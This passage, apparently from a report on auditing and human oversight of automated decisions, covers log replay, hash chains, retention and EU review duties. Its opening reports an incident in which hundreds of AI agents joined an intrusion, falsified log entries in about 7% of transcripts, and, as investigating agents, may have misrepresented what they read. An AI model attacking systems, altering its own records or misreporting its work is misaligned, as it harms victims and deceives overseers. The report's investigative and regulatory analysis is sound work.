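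OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers had about 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents left messages for each other, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, reading them all once at 300 tokens a minute would take about 72,000 hours, or a full year's work for 40 people.

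Like the decisions they recorded, the complete logs were too much for people to check, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early draft chart. They also ran on one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misrepresented some of what they read.

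The transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

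METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers and the broad sequence of events seem fairly reliable, because the researchers could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. The descriptions of the agents' reasoning are less certain, since many rely on summaries that nobody had time to check against the full transcript.

### Running the decision again

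In a replay, an investigator runs the recorded inputs through the same version of the system and compares the result with the original. If the bank's fraud model does not change between runs, it should give a score of 0.83 again. The investigator can then change one input at a time. Replacing the false £0 with the customer's real payment history might lower the score to 0.4, which would be strong evidence that the data fault caused the hold.

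Replay is harder for a system that keeps learning. If the bank updates its model every night, a version number in the log is not enough to replay a decision three months later. The bank must also have kept a copy of that version.

Language models are also hard to replay because they usually choose each word at random from several likely ones. Storing the number that started the random sequence helps, but small rounding differences between computers can still change a choice. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way in a replay, the whole run has only about a 13% chance of matching the original (0.99^200).

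An investigator could run the system many times and count how often it repeats the action. If it takes a harmful action in 5% of runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeated runs would show that the system is capable of the action and roughly how often to expect it, but not exactly what led to it in the original incident. The log for a system that samples its outputs must therefore include the outputs themselves.

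Replay also can't show how other people would have reacted to a different decision. An investigator can rerun a trading program with a smaller order, but the other traders' recorded orders were responses to the original, larger one.

In the Hugging Face case, replay was not available for the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Restricting access to the model was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could allow supervised runs on computers with no outside connection.

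### Detecting altered records

A company that has made a costly mistake has a reason to change its logs, and a software agent that expects somebody to check its work sometimes does too. METR estimates that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations.

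A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change in the record produces a different code. In a chain, the software calculates each code from the new record and the previous code together:

new hash = H(new record, previous hash)

A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of shares in the new order, and keeps the last three digits.

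| Order | Original shares | Original hash | After someone changes the first order | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 300 | 770 |
| 3 | 150 | 050 | 150 | 540 |

Changing the first order changes every later hash. In this toy example it would be easy to find another set of orders with the same final hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

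Someone who controls the whole log could still change a record and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the company has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody it does not control, such as a regulator or an auditor. If it does so every hour, nobody can secretly change a record more than an hour old, because the recalculated chain would not match the hash the auditor holds. The hash does not reveal the records, so the auditor learns nothing about customers from it.

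A hash chain can't show that a record was false when written or was never written. If an agent writes its own log, the chain will preserve whatever the agent put there. A separate program that the agent cannot change should write the log instead, preferably at the point where the action takes effect.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Storing a short record of every decision is affordable even for the largest systems. At two kilobytes each, records for the 42.2 billion videos that users published on TikTok in one quarter would take up about 84 terabytes. Keeping a copy of each video, at five megabytes, would take 211,000 terabytes. A platform could instead store short records for everything and full copies only for removed videos and a random sample of the rest. Copies of the 188.3 million videos removed that quarter would take up about 940 terabytes. A reviewer could then see the same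 video the software assessed, which the EU's public database of moderation decisions does not allow.

Reporting to regulators adds costs beyond storage. In its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025), ESMA concluded that much of the burden on financial firms came from overlapping reporting systems, and that the EU should review them together instead of amending one rule at a time.

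Privacy is often a better reason than cost to keep fewer records. If London's police stored every face that their live facial recognition scans, investigators could look for people the software had missed, but the police would also have a record of where millions of passers-by had been. The EU's AI Act requires a narrower log for remote facial recognition, which must include the input data for searches that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This protects people who did not match, but investigators can't use the log to explain why the software missed someone. Tests with volunteers, like those at the National Physical Laboratory, are a better way to measure misses.

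Minimum retention periods range from days to years. EU trading firms must keep order records for five years. NERC's disturbance-monitoring standard requires grid companies to keep data retrievable for only ten days, so engineers have to request it quickly. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the companies that provide and use these systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

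Six months is too short a time to keep logs of some decisions. A lender that counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year could delete the log before learning that the decision was wrong. An organisation should work out how long its mistakes typically take to surface and keep the records for longer than that.

An organization that logs automated decisions can limit the harm to privacy by deleting most full inputs early, unless an alert or complaint arrives first. An alert should automatically preserve all records connected with it, even if the staff who investigate see no reason for concern. OpenAI's first alert came 23 days before it discovered its agents' part in the intrusion, so a log that deleted everything after ten days would have lost the earliest evidence by then.

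## What laws require a human to review

Some laws require a person to take part in particular decisions, so an organisation can keep full records, audit samples and watch its control charts and still break the law. The main European rules require three kinds of human involvement. Some require a person to look at every case of a certain kind before the decision takes effect. Others require human involvement only after someone complains or asks for a review. A third group requires that people can supervise and stop the system, whether or not they examine any particular decision.

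The PNR (passenger name record) Directive requires airlines to send booking data to police units. The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through an app, such as couriers and drivers.

| Duty attaches to | Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision | PNR Directive, as the EU's top court reads it | Staff "individually review any positive match" | In force |
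| Each decision | AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people confirm a biometric identification | Starts December 2027 |
| Each decision | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Suspending or closing a worker's account is a decision "taken by a human being" | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| A complaint | Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Platforms decide complaints "not solely on the basis of automated means" | In force |
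| A request | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform reviews a decision and replies within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| The system | AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | People can "effectively" oversee, override and stop it | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The system | RTS 6, for trading firms | Real-time monitoring and a kill switch | In force |
| The system | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(1) | An evaluation at least every two years | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

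### Every match in airline booking data

Under the PNR Directive, each country has a passenger information unit, which receives details such as names, itineraries and means of payment. Its software checks every passenger against databases of wanted people and objects. It can also check them against "pre-determined criteria", which are travel patterns that the authorities associate with terrorism or serious crime.

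A Belgian association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. The case went to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), which upheld the directive in June 2022, but only on a narrow reading. According to the judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), human checks of the software's matches from 2018 and 2019 showed that at least five out of six of the individuals it had identified were wrongly matched. The court still accepted the system because a match leads first to a human check, and it held that the system's suitability depends essentially on that check working properly.

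Staff must therefore review every match individually, whether it came from a database or a pattern. They may pass a match to the police or customs only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion and they have no reason to believe that the software's results are discriminatory. The court also requires countries to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria. The unit must document each review so that others can check whether it was lawful. An authority may not base a decision that seriously affects a passenger on the automated match alone. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the reviewer's result takes priority.

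The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. If nobody can understand why a program produced a match, reviewers cannot check the reasons for it and passengers cannot challenge them. The wording might still permit a model that people train, examine and then leave unchanged, but the court's concern about opacity would count against such a model if nobody could explain its matches.

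The judgment therefore combines a duty to review each match with duties that cover the whole system. The patterns must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against. The authorities must review the patterns regularly and use what they learn from wrong matches to reduce further errors. Germany had 83 patterns in use in October 2025, according to the government's answer to parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The oldest had been in use for almost four years, but the list of start dates doesn't show how often, if at all, staff had reviewed it.

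### Why reviewing every match is possible

The number of reviewers this kind of duty requires depends heavily on how many cases the software flags. The German government publishes most of the figures needed to calculate that number, including those for 2025 in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
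| Cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases as a share of passengers | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |

The unit had 100 staff in June 2026. If each of them spent 1,600 hours a year only reviewing matches, they would have about 39 minutes for each of the 247,042 cases in 2025. In practice they have less, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data that year. Reviewing every passenger at the same pace would take about 72,000 people, and spending even 30 seconds on each booking would take more than 900.

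The duty is workable only because the software flags about one passenger in 716, and that share can vary a lot. A letter from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, cites European Commission statistics for 2019, when automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers across the EU. At that rate, Germany would have had more than a million cases in 2025 and needed over 400 people to review them as thoroughly as it reviewed the actual ones. Whoever writes the patterns and chooses the databases therefore determines how much time reviewers have for each case.

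The time available for each case is shrinking slightly. The number of cases rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, while the unit grew by under 8%, from 93 people in October 2025 to 100 the following June. Naito's formula for supervisory load describes this gradual pressure, although a difference of a few minutes per case may not matter yet.

The German reviewers seem to exercise judgement, since they rejected most of the software's suggestions in 2025 and passed on only 41% of the cases. But the figures do not show how many of those decisions were right. Border police and customs found 12,819 passengers who were the people named in an alert, but the government has no analysis of the results of another 76,204 referrals about wanted objects.

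Like any check limited to the actions a system takes, the review cannot find people the software missed, and the court acknowledged that there could be some. The court also did not say how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out. A country whose patterns produce many false positives could therefore keep using them for some time by hiring more reviewers.

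### Biometric matches and workers' accounts

The AI Act's strictest rule on individual decisions concerns remote biometric identification, or recognising people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

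As with airline passengers, the duty applies only to matches. If the AI Act applied in Britain, the 2,077 live facial recognition alerts the Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25 would have required two checks each, or 4,154 in total, about 11 a day. Checking every scanned face twice would have required more than 6 million checks.

Requiring a second person to confirm each match reduces wrong confirmations but also blocks more correct ones. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but almost 10% of the true ones will be rejected by at least one checker.

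The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two people not influencing each other. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, discusses this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on the four-eyes principle and other safeguards. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, as in a platform's blind second review, neither knows what the other decided. The AI Act's word "separately" seems to fit a parallel check better.

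Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, not just confirm one made by software. The same applies to other decisions that would harm the worker as much. Software can still assign jobs and set pay.

Suppose a delivery company's software assigns 500,000 jobs a day, and the company closes 500 accounts a month. If a manager spends an hour on each closure, the work takes about four people. But people could not decide each of the 15 million monthly job assignments at the speed customers expect. The directive's duty is practical because it applies to decisions that are both rare and serious. It will still be inconvenient at times, since a company that wants to suspend a courier at three in the morning needs somebody on duty who can decide.

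A directive takes effect through national law. If a country missed the 2 December 2026 deadline, a courier there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

### Duties that begin with a complaint

The Digital Services Act allows a content platform's software to remove a post without human review. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not by software alone. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies.

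Pingen reported that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years. If a person spent 30 seconds on each complaint, the work would take about 430 full-time reviewers across the EU, or about 4,300 at five minutes each. The industry could employ either number, since TikTok alone has 3,738 moderators for the EU. The law's wording also doesn't rule out using software for part of the work, such as sorting complaints or suggesting a decision.

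The workload now depends on users as well as on the software. A platform could reduce it by making fewer mistakes or by hiding the complaint button. The law requires complaint systems to be easy to find and use, partly to prevent platforms from hiding them. But a duty that starts with a complaint protects only people who know about a decision and think it worth contesting. For example, if software shows a post to fewer people, the person who wrote it can complain only if the platform tells them. The Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to do this.

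Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask a platform to explain an automated decision and to review it. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, with reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. For account closures, the directive requires a human to make the original decision rather than relying on later review, perhaps because two weeks is a long time for someone who cannot work.

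### Duties to supervise the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and interrupt the system. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

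Apart from the special rule for biometrics, these are powers to intervene, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to review each output. People disagree about whether someone who rarely uses these powers is providing enough oversight.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. Some of these organisations must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe their arrangements for oversight and complaints in the assessment. DLA Piper points out that a maker can design a system that permits oversight, but the buyer controls many of the conditions that make oversight effective, such as how much time reviewers have and how the organisation measures productivity.

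The AI Act's annex of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. A conventional relay isn't covered, because the Act defines AI as software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, as a relay does when it applies the IEC curve. A machine-learning model that decided when to trip a breaker would probably count as high-risk. A program that suggests relay settings to an engineer is harder to classify, since the Act makes exceptions for some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision.

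If such a model ever controlled a breaker, meeting the duty to provide a way to stop it would take some care. The Act requires a stop that halts the system in a safe state, and switching off a faulty relay is safe only if another relay is protecting the same line.

The list does not include trading programs or ordinary content moderation, and its entry on credit scoring leaves out software that detects financial fraud. Article 14 therefore does not cover most of the fastest and busiest systems, which other laws govern. RTS 6, for example, requires trading firms to monitor their algorithms and keep a kill switch.

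The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including biometric identification and electricity supply, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Until then, organisations can follow Article 14 to prepare, but they aren't required to.

The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its automated systems' decisions affect the people who work through it. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must act to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to change the system or stop using it. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override its decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing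 so.

A system that makes 500,000 decisions a day could make 365 million between evaluations two years apart. A platform would need its own monitoring to find a fault sooner.

### What regulators expect from the people involved

A law that calls for a human decision would achieve little if a person could satisfy it by clicking "approve". European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the general EU rule on solely automated decisions. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the guidelines treat a decision as automated unless a person has the authority and competence to change it, and that this person should also consider information other than the software's output. Levitina objects that the GDPR holds organisations responsible for providing human review but sets no standards for the quality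 of the reviewers, who may have biases of their own.

The EDPS paper examines what makes oversight work and offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a real, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It adopts four conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues.

- The system gives the person a way to intervene and override it.
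- The person has the information needed to understand and judge its decisions.
- The person is free to use that power. Poland's employment service used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.
- The person's intentions fit the role. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number they issued.

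The last condition is probably the hardest to write into a law. The paper describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with advice from software. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Appointing an overseer, even one with full authority, would not have corrected the bias in that case.

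The EDPS considers oversight most valuable while a person can still stop a decision from taking effect. It accepts that this is often impractical at high volumes and that people may review a representative sample instead, although sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can miss errors outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, checking for differences between groups, and using the results to correct the system.

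In 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Institutions use it to assess, among other things, whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, whether more than one person independently checks high-stakes decisions, and whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The last safeguard would have helped at Knight Capital, which had no written rules for when to disconnect a failing system. An institution could satisfy every item and still break a law that requires individual review, because the checklist does not test legal compliance.

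Its suggestion to sample decision logs at a defined rate, for example 10% of the total, works badly at scale. For TikTok's 258.69 million actions in half a year, 10% would be almost 26 million reviews, which would take about 270 people at 30 seconds per review. The 9,500 reviews in the earlier sampling example would give a precise enough estimate for most purposes. For an office that makes 500 decisions a year, 10% is only 50, and even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could be almost 6%. An organisation should work out the number of reviews from the precision it needs, and set a percentage only if it has another reason to.

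The checklist also states that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, an organisation should not use it until it has dealt with the risks. Passenger screening appears to fail that test because at least five in six matches are wrong. The CJEU reached a different result because the software only draws up a list for people to check. That distinction is reasonable as long as the check comes before any consequence for the passenger. False matches still cause harm, however, since each one leads an official to study the travel data of somebody who had done nothing to justify it.

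Both documents encourage organisations to measure how often people overrule the software, but the rate is hard to interpret. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As DLA Piper notes, a system with almost no overrides may be performing very well, or people may be relying on it too much. Germany's passenger unit rejects 59% of its cases, which could be because its reviewers are careful or because many of the cases are obvious mistakes.

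Planted errors, like the test items that platforms mix into moderators' queues, can help distinguish between these explanations. Airport security systems sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately tell the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS checklist proposes similar tests for people who supervise automated decisions, with a record of how accurately and quickly they respond. If reviewers approve 95% of real cases but catch nearly all the planted errors, the high approval rate is much less worrying.

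## Whether supervising the whole system counts as human involvement

Supervising a system as a whole, however well, does not satisfy a law that requires a person to decide a case or confirm a match. The EU's airline data rules contain such a requirement, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a Canadian directive under which a human must make the final decision in federal systems at the two highest impact levels. Other laws require human oversight in more general terms. An organisation could argue that it already complies with those because people set its system's limits, watch its error rates and can halt it.

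### What the legal texts leave open

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critical paper on human review of machine decisions, describes the meaning of this requirement as "complex and not yet clear in legal terms".

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of legal penalties, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, whether or not anyone is present. It cites draft European Commission guidelines under which a system stays in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot overturn its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same article into a checklist for hiring software. Its stricter test is whether a human "remains in control of individual decision-making processes".

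The wording of Article 14 seems to favour the looser reading. It lists powers that people must have and separately requires two people to confirm each biometric match. That second requirement would add much less if the general requirement already put a person in control of every decision. But even a power to override is hard to provide in a fast system. If a machine-learning model tripped a breaker within a tenth of a second, engineers could change its settings or switch it off but could not override that trip. Article 14 requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which may allow such a model.

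Article 22 of the GDPR leaves less room to count supervision of the whole system as human involvement, because it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this wording naturally calls for a person to take part in the decision itself, which someone who chose a threshold last month does not do. They also cite the EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. An organisation therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person act on the score at the last step.

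### The argument for counting it

The argument that system-level oversight is human involvement has three premises.

1. The law requires human involvement so that people control outcomes.
2. In fast or high-volume systems, people control outcomes through limits, thresholds and halts.
3. People who choose and use those controls are therefore involved in what the system does.

The Knight Capital and police facial recognition threshold cases are good evidence that limits and thresholds control outcomes. Reviewing each decision often gives people less control than it appears to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. Some reviewers are still useful, such as Germany's airline data staff, who reject 59% of the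 cases they see.

Whether choosing a setting counts as involvement depends on how broadly one defines the system's task. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of a lift. If its task is only to move between floors, no human takes part, because lifts no longer have operators. If the task includes choosing a floor, the passengers make most of the decisions. Similarly, a relay trips without anyone taking part, at a current that an engineer chose. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers who look only at the person present at a single decision overlook the many others who shape it.

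People design every automated system, so a law requiring human involvement would change nothing if design counted. Baum and Laux offer a way to distinguish involvement from design. In what they call anticipatory control, someone sets limits for a particular use of a system, can inspect how it behaves, and can revise the limits while it is in service. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot intervene in time but may be able to adjust how sensitive the braking is.

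To count as an overseer, a person must also be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. Citigroup's staff could have lowered their pandemic threshold at any time, but nobody reviewed it for two years, so they barely qualify as overseers. Baum and Laux add that anticipatory control affects the process and never a particular decision. Their account supports the claim that an engineer oversees a relay, but not that the engineer took part when it tripped last night.

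The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that only outcomes matter legally. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in an automated decision might play. Some concern outcomes, such as correcting errors, taking over when the machine fails, or slowing it down. Others concern how an organisation treats the person affected, such as giving reasons, showing that person respect, or answering for the result. Crootof and colleagues think audits and performance measures may be enough to correct errors, but that protecting dignity calls for a right to contest certain decisions.

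They want governments to regulate people and machines together, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They do not claim that this would satisfy a law requiring a human decision.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have similarly asked whether a commander who does not approve each attack can still control weapons that select their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

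- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons, and would act differently if those reasons, or the facts behind them, were different.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts, so limits chosen in advance could satisfy both. The conditions are still demanding. Knight's router failed the tracking condition because it kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. It probably failed the tracing condition too, since nobody at the firm seems to have realised that the new code could restart Power Peg.

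The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons matter. In the Iberian blackout, a relay that disconnected a power plant too early responded to the owner's wish to protect the plant, but not to the need to keep the grid running. Somebody has to decide which reason takes priority before anyone can say whether the relay was under meaningful control.

These ideas support system-level oversight only by analogy. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as a mainly academic concept that has no agreed definition and is too unclear to apply directly in legislation. A company could also meet both conditions while pursuing a bad aim, because the conditions concern who is responsible for a system, not whether it treats people fairly.

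### Facts that the rule ignores

Suppose a welfare office's software stops a woman's payments because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. The software applied its rule correctly, so a sampling audit might record no error. Changing a threshold would not help, because the software has no data on hospital stays. Green argues that government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, and that algorithms cannot adapt to situations their rules were not designed for.

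A defender of system-level oversight can reply that an official who checked her file before the payments stopped might not have seen the hospital stay either. She knows about it, so letting her request a review and explain may help more than a routine check. Green acknowledges that officials' discretion can lead to biased or arbitrary treatment, which is one reason governments adopt algorithms.

This reply is convincing if the woman hears about the decision promptly and can respond, but not if the letter goes to her home and the deadline passes while she is still in hospital. The office could reduce that risk by speaking to her before it stops the payments, but then a person would again be handling each case.

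### Mistakes in a system that works well on average

Suppose a bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts a month on suspicion of fraud, and 3% of the freezes are mistakes. If staff deciding every case would get 8% wrong, the software wrongly freezes 30 accounts instead of 80. That is a good reason to use the software, but the lower error rate doesn't help a customer who can't pay the rent because their account was wrongly frozen.

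The bank can offer these customers a review on request. This can only correct decisions that customers know about, and how many it helps depends on whether they know they can ask. If one in five of the 30 complains, and reviewers correct 90% of the mistakes brought to them, about 5 customers get their accounts back. If the bank tells everyone why it froze their account and how to object, and four in five complain, about 22 get their accounts back.

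The review also has to come in time:

time to learn of the decision + time to complain + time to review < time until the harm becomes permanent

If the customer complains the day after the freeze but the bank takes two weeks to respond, the review comes too late for rent due in ten days. The bank can refund a late fee afterwards, but it may not be able to undo an eviction.

### Who answers for a decision

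When several people supervise a system, each can blame another for a mistake. For example, the supplier built the classifier, a manager chose the threshold, and an auditor approved the results. With per-decision review, at least one person has signed off on each case.

But Crootof and colleagues warn that the human closest to a machine often takes the blame for faults that others were better placed to prevent. They cite 16 known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than a second before a crash, which formally left the driver in control.

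An organisation can instead decide beforehand who is responsible for the system. RTS 6, for example, requires a designated person to authorise each new trading algorithm. The tracing condition also requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if, for example, a platform's engineers know that a classifier is unreliable in Hungarian but think its use is somebody else's concern, while the manager who answers to the public believes it works in every language.

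The AI Act moved in this direction as lawmakers revised it. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it divided duties between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, so nobody was responsible for how people and machines worked together. The final Act partly fills that gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence and authority.

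Even a named owner of the system can't fully replace someone who considered the case. The owner can explain why the threshold for removing posts is 0.8, but a user wants to know why the software removed their post. To answer, the owner needs a record of the decision and time to read it. When the system makes many decisions, the owner has time to do this for only a few of the people affected.

### Four decisions compared

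Whether these replies succeed depends largely on whether the decision concerns an identified person, whether that person can contest it in time, and whether people can reverse it.

| Decision | Identified person? | Reversible? | Contestable in time? | What EU law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip | No | The line, yes; a blackout, no | No | No human oversight under the AI Act for a conventional relay |
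| Blocked order | A firm or its client | Usually, perhaps at a worse price | Usually | Automatic checks and system-level oversight |
| Removed post | Yes | Yes, but the audience may be gone | Sometimes | Human involvement in complaints |
| Passenger stopped after a match | Yes | No | Rarely | Individual review of every match |

System-level oversight is easiest to defend when a protective relay trips, even though nobody can contest the trip in time and its effects may be permanent. A trip involves no judgment about a person, and waiting for human review would only prolong the fault.

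Automatic load shedding is a harder case because it cuts power to particular districts, including to anyone there who depends on a ventilator at home. Engineers can take account of such people only beforehand, for example by asking customers about medical equipment and setting relays to disconnect those customers' circuits last. The AI Act does not cover conventional relays, so describing their settings as human oversight under Article 14 is an analogy.

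When software blocks an order, the loss is usually money, and a trader can ask the firm's risk staff to make an exception. The law treats the automatic block as a safeguard and does not require a person to review each one. A private investor may be worse off than a professional trader. If a broker's software blocks her sale of $10,000 of shares and the price falls 7% before anybody answers the phone, she loses $700. The broker can compensate her later if she can show that the block was a mistake.

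If a platform removes a holiday photograph, reviewing a complaint three days later is probably an adequate remedy, but the same delay is too long for a post about a vote the next day. Platforms should therefore review such urgent posts before removing them or put complaints about them first in the queue.

Liu and Xu place content moderation among the tasks in which AI may propose decisions but humans must supervise. If this means that a person must approve each action, people would have to approve about 1.4 million a day for TikTok in the EU alone. A platform could comply without having people review each post if supervising the system as a whole is enough.

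A passenger stopped after a software match is the clearest case for individual review. The passenger probably does not know that software picked them out, and cannot get back a missed flight. Most of the matches the EU court considered were wrong, but there would be reason for human review even if 99 in 100 were right, because the hundredth passenger would still have no chance to object before officers acted. System-level oversight is also needed, because the people who choose the databases and travel patterns determine how many passengers the software flags and how long reviewers have for each one.

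Supervising the whole system seems sufficient when a decision does not judge anyone in particular, or when the person affected finds out about it and can have it corrected before the harm becomes permanent. Otherwise, a person should review the decision before it takes effect.

### How an organisation could show that its oversight works

Green proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight." A government agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

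This would have exposed the police facial recognition threshold to outside scrutiny if the rules also required new approval for each important change of settings. But the public could approve a system that works badly for a small minority, so individuals would still need a way to complain.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an engineer who studies a month of a relay's trips and corrects its settings is providing oversight, even without intervening in any individual decision. They still recommend at least three layers: people who can correct single outputs in real time, people who study combined results, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. An organisation could not use their framework to justify removing the real-time layer merely to save money. They say researchers still need to answer, among other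 questions, what to do when effective human oversight is impossible.

Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 may protect people better than someone who approves every decision without thinking. They admit it is hard to say how much a supervisor must reduce the risk, because there is no objective measure of "safe enough".

An organisation can still keep evidence of what its overseers do. It could record when they last changed a limit and why, how quickly they halted the system in a drill, how long people waited to hear of a decision and to have it reviewed, and how often reviewers reversed decisions. A regulator could check those records against the system's logs, which it could not do with a general assurance that people are in control.
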